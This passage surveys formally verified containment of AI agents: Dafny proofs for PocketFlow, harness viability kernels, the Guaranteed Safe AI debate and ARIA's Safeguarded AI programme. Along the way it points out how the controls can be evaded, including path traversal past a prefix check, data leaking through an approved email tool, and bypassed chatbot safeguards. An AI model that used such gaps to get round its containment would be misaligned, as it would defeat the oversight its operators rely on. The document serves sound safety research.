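*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The Dafny code represents the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any value of the action type. The checker accepts the proof only if it holds for all those values.

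PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and the proof establishes three rules:

1. The agent reads files only under a chosen workspace folder.
2. It calls only tools on an approved list.
3. It takes no more than a set number of steps.

The proof uses a simple description of the framework, for which the rules are easy to prove by induction, and a detailed one that follows the framework's own steps. Dafny checks that every detailed step corresponds to a simple step with the same action and a matching effect, so the rules also hold for the detailed description. A refused action counts as a step with no effect. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python.

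The first rule in the published theorem requires only that a file's path start with the name of the workspace folder. If that folder is /work, the path /work/../secrets passes the test but normally leads outside the folder. Another part of the program may resolve such paths first, but the theorem doesn't require it. The second rule checks only which tool the agent calls, so an approved email tool could still send a confidential file to a stranger.

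Writing formal descriptions by hand is slow, so Moon and Varshney had language models write them. To stop a model from just restating what the code already does, they normally hid the code while it wrote the safety property. Each result had to be valid Dafny, and the checker had to reject both a version with most of the proof removed and a version with a deliberate modelling error.

They ran this process on two agents, with the code hidden and with it visible. All four runs passed the tests, and Dafny checked each path through the agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, but one of the resulting specifications checked nothing useful. The second agent read documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had fields only for files and tools. With the code hidden, the language model used the tool field to represent documents, so the rule restricted them. With the code visible, it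 left the field empty because the agent had no such tool calls. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then satisfied because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted the documents. Moon and Varshney propose also testing that each rule applies to something the agent can do.

They also ran the compiled Python on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. This test checked the program's own record, so it could not reveal unrecorded effects.

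Moon and Varshney acknowledge that such bypasses are outside the theorem, which assumes that every external effect the agent can cause goes through the interface. Bugs in Python or the operating system could break this assumption, so they also recommend running the agent in an isolated environment. Their model of the framework leaves out timing, hardware faults and several processes running at once, so no proof covers the running program in these respects.

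The interface also limits these guarantees. If one permitted action is "run any command", the agent can do almost anything. And a rule about actions and their arguments can't express whether a reply is truthful or manipulative, because that depends on what the words mean. Moon and Varshney leave such properties to other methods, and they leave larger frameworks to future work.

### When a model of the agent forgets its history

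Refusing an action is not always safe, because a robot that refuses every steering command still keeps moving. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) study a *harness*, which is software that can carry out, rewrite or delay an agent's proposed action, among other responses. They look for the states from which some choice of responses keeps the system admissible forever. The set of these states is called a viability kernel.

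The answer depends on which proposals the agent may make, and those depend on its history as well as the current state. A designer might simplify the model by listing, for each state, every proposal that any history could produce. This list is complete, but using it can make a safe system impossible to certify.

Zhong and Zhu prove this with a small example, restated here as a database in either an old or a new format. An agent always proposes updates in the format it began its task with. An update in the wrong format corrupts the data, and the harness can only carry out what the agent proposes. If the model includes history, the two combinations in which the agent's format matches the database's are safe forever. Without history, the model must allow for either kind of update at any time. The harness has no safe response to the wrong kind, so the kernel is empty.

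Their first theorem shows that this simplification never certifies an unsafe state but may lose safe ones. It loses none if and only if, for every proposal possible in a state of the original kernel, a single response is safe for all the histories that could have led to that proposal.

The loss in the example is total because the harness can't block updates. If it could block them without harm, both database states would be safe in the simplified model too, but the harness could no longer guarantee that any work gets done, because an agent might always propose the wrong format and have every update blocked.

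The second theorem concerns what a harness can learn from a proposal. Suppose only one of two servers holds the current data, the harness doesn't know which, and it must send each update to one of them. Neither choice is safe in both cases. But if the agent proposes "resume" only when server A is current and "restart" only when server B is, the harness can tell from the proposal which server is current. Seeing the proposal never makes certification harder, because the harness can always ignore the proposal. It makes certification possible when the proposal distinguishes between situations that have no safe response in common.

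This guarantee depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent proposed "resume" while server B was current, it would cause the error the harness is meant to prevent. Moon and Varshney avoid this dependence by allowing any action at any time, but then a proposal gives no information about the hidden situation.

### Safe stalling

A harness that always waits may stay safe forever without finishing a task, so Zhong and Zhu calculate safety and progress separately. For safety, they compute a viability kernel by repeated deletion, as in the spaceship example. For progress, they start with the set of situations in which the goal has verifiably been reached. In each round, they add every safe situation in which the harness has a response that leads into the set, whatever happens next. The round in which a situation is added gives a limit on the number of steps from there to the goal. A situation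 in which the harness can only wait may therefore be in the viability kernel, but it is never added to the progress set.

The experiment used language models from three families on 30 tasks that each required two, four or six updates. Only one of two servers was current at any time. An update sometimes failed to take effect even though the server acknowledged it, and repeating an update that had taken effect was an error. Each version of the harness ran 450 episodes. In 22 of them, the language model made an invalid proposal, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The table shows the other 428.

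| Harness | Safety violations | Tasks finished | Tasks known to be finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Does not know which server is current | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can use only server A | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether an update took effect | 0 | 410 | none |

The complete harness never needed more than two attempts per update, as the theory predicts. The harness that could use only server A usually finished, but only because server B was rarely needed, so its progress could not be guaranteed.

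Much of this outcome follows from the design. Zhong and Zhu programmed the second harness to wait whenever it couldn't identify the right server, so it could neither make an error nor finish. They note that the experiment doesn't directly test the theorem about history. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. The complete harness had to repeat 85 updates, but the 18 unfinished tasks in the last row contained at most 72 updates. If both versions faced the same failures, as the design suggests, at least 85 updates should have been missing.

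### Guaranteed Safe AI

File paths and step counts exist inside a computer, which can record them exactly. To rule out harm elsewhere, a proof needs a description of how actions affect the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
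- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argues that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper cites bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of engineering brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Tegmark went further in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, and proposed making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds.

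### The sceptics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world itself. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars showed that the code was free of certain bugs, but it did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

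Dickson doubted that anyone could build the world models the proposal needs. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its initial state. Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but not to help with modelling soon enough. Even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

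Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, made a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A language model has far too many weights to verify, and adding a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate. He also doubted that building AI systems that only answer questions would avoid the risks of agents, because a user can repeatedly ask such a system for the best next action and carry it out.

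Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of the limits are fundamental. One result is that even simple forms of checking a system's meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. That doesn't rule out fast proofs for systems designed to be easy to check, such as PocketFlow.

### The proponents' replies

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that large models are intractable to verify. The guarantees apply to the effects of a model's outputs, so its weights can stay unverified. They also don't require zero risk, a point Martinez Suñe also made to Dickson. A proof might show, for example, that a temperature has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding its limit.

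Her main reply is that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. For a virus, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

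This replaces an impossible calculation with a smaller one, but relying on the shortcut requires evidence that it works. Checking pairs could miss viral proteins that open a cell only by acting together. It also wouldn't cover gene editing that inserts harmful DNA into cells, another danger Dickson mentions.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a guarantee that avoids the biology. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop synthesis machines from making anything else. This is the same kind of rule as PocketFlow's list of tools. The proof wouldn't establish that the sequences are harmless, which the board would still have to judge. Researchers also couldn't make a new sequence until the board approved it.

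Lists work less well when harmless-looking steps combine. A commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of a program that sends normal requests to a remote database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe the bugs in every system the program might contact.

Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates point to closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible and to general AI when asked why it matters. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

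The two sides therefore disagree about whether a world model can allow for everything that might happen without ruling out useful actions. A model in which any action might cause a disaster would be perfectly reliable, but it would rule out every action. This disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since neither side expects a proof about a large model's weights or a chatbot's honesty.

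### What became of the proposal

The largest test was to come from Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could run physical systems with mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says the original plan rested on the assumption, since disproved, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

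Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In a revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million originally meant for training AI systems now goes to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

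The programme has therefore turned first to software, where Dickson accepted that formal verification is useful. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. Moon and Varshney's empty tool field is an example of what those people would have to notice.

### What bounds on state and bounds on actions catch

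The table compares a proven bound on a model's internal state with a proven rule on its actions.

| Situation | Bound on internal state | Rule on actions |
|---|---|---|
| A calm agent requests a forbidden payment | Misses it | Blocks it |
| An agent makes many small payments | Misses them | Blocks them if the rule tracks the total |
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice | May make it less likely | Misses it if any text is allowed |
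| A model's internal state changes before it acts | May detect the change | Detects nothing until a forbidden request |
| A robot drives at a permitted speed towards a person | Misses it without a measure of distance | Misses it without a measure of distance |
| A company replaces the model | Needs a new proof | Still holds |

Rules on actions work best when the harmful actions are few and easy to name. They are hardest to apply to text, because the same type of action, writing a reply, can produce either a recipe or a threat. Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter checks text before it leaves the system, but its rule is a learned score, which can be wrong in the same way as a barrier learned from hidden vectors.

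As with the earlier speed command, enforcing a rule on the actions of the robot in the table also requires measuring its distance to the person and predicting how that distance will change. A guarantee on a physical system's actions therefore still requires a model of the world state.

A system can use both kinds of bound. In the payment example, a monitor on the model's hidden state could lower the spending limit from $1,000 to $100 whenever it detected something unusual. If the monitor can never raise the limit above $1,000, its mistakes can't break the original guarantee. A false alarm would delay some legitimate payments, and a missed detection would leave the limit at $1,000.
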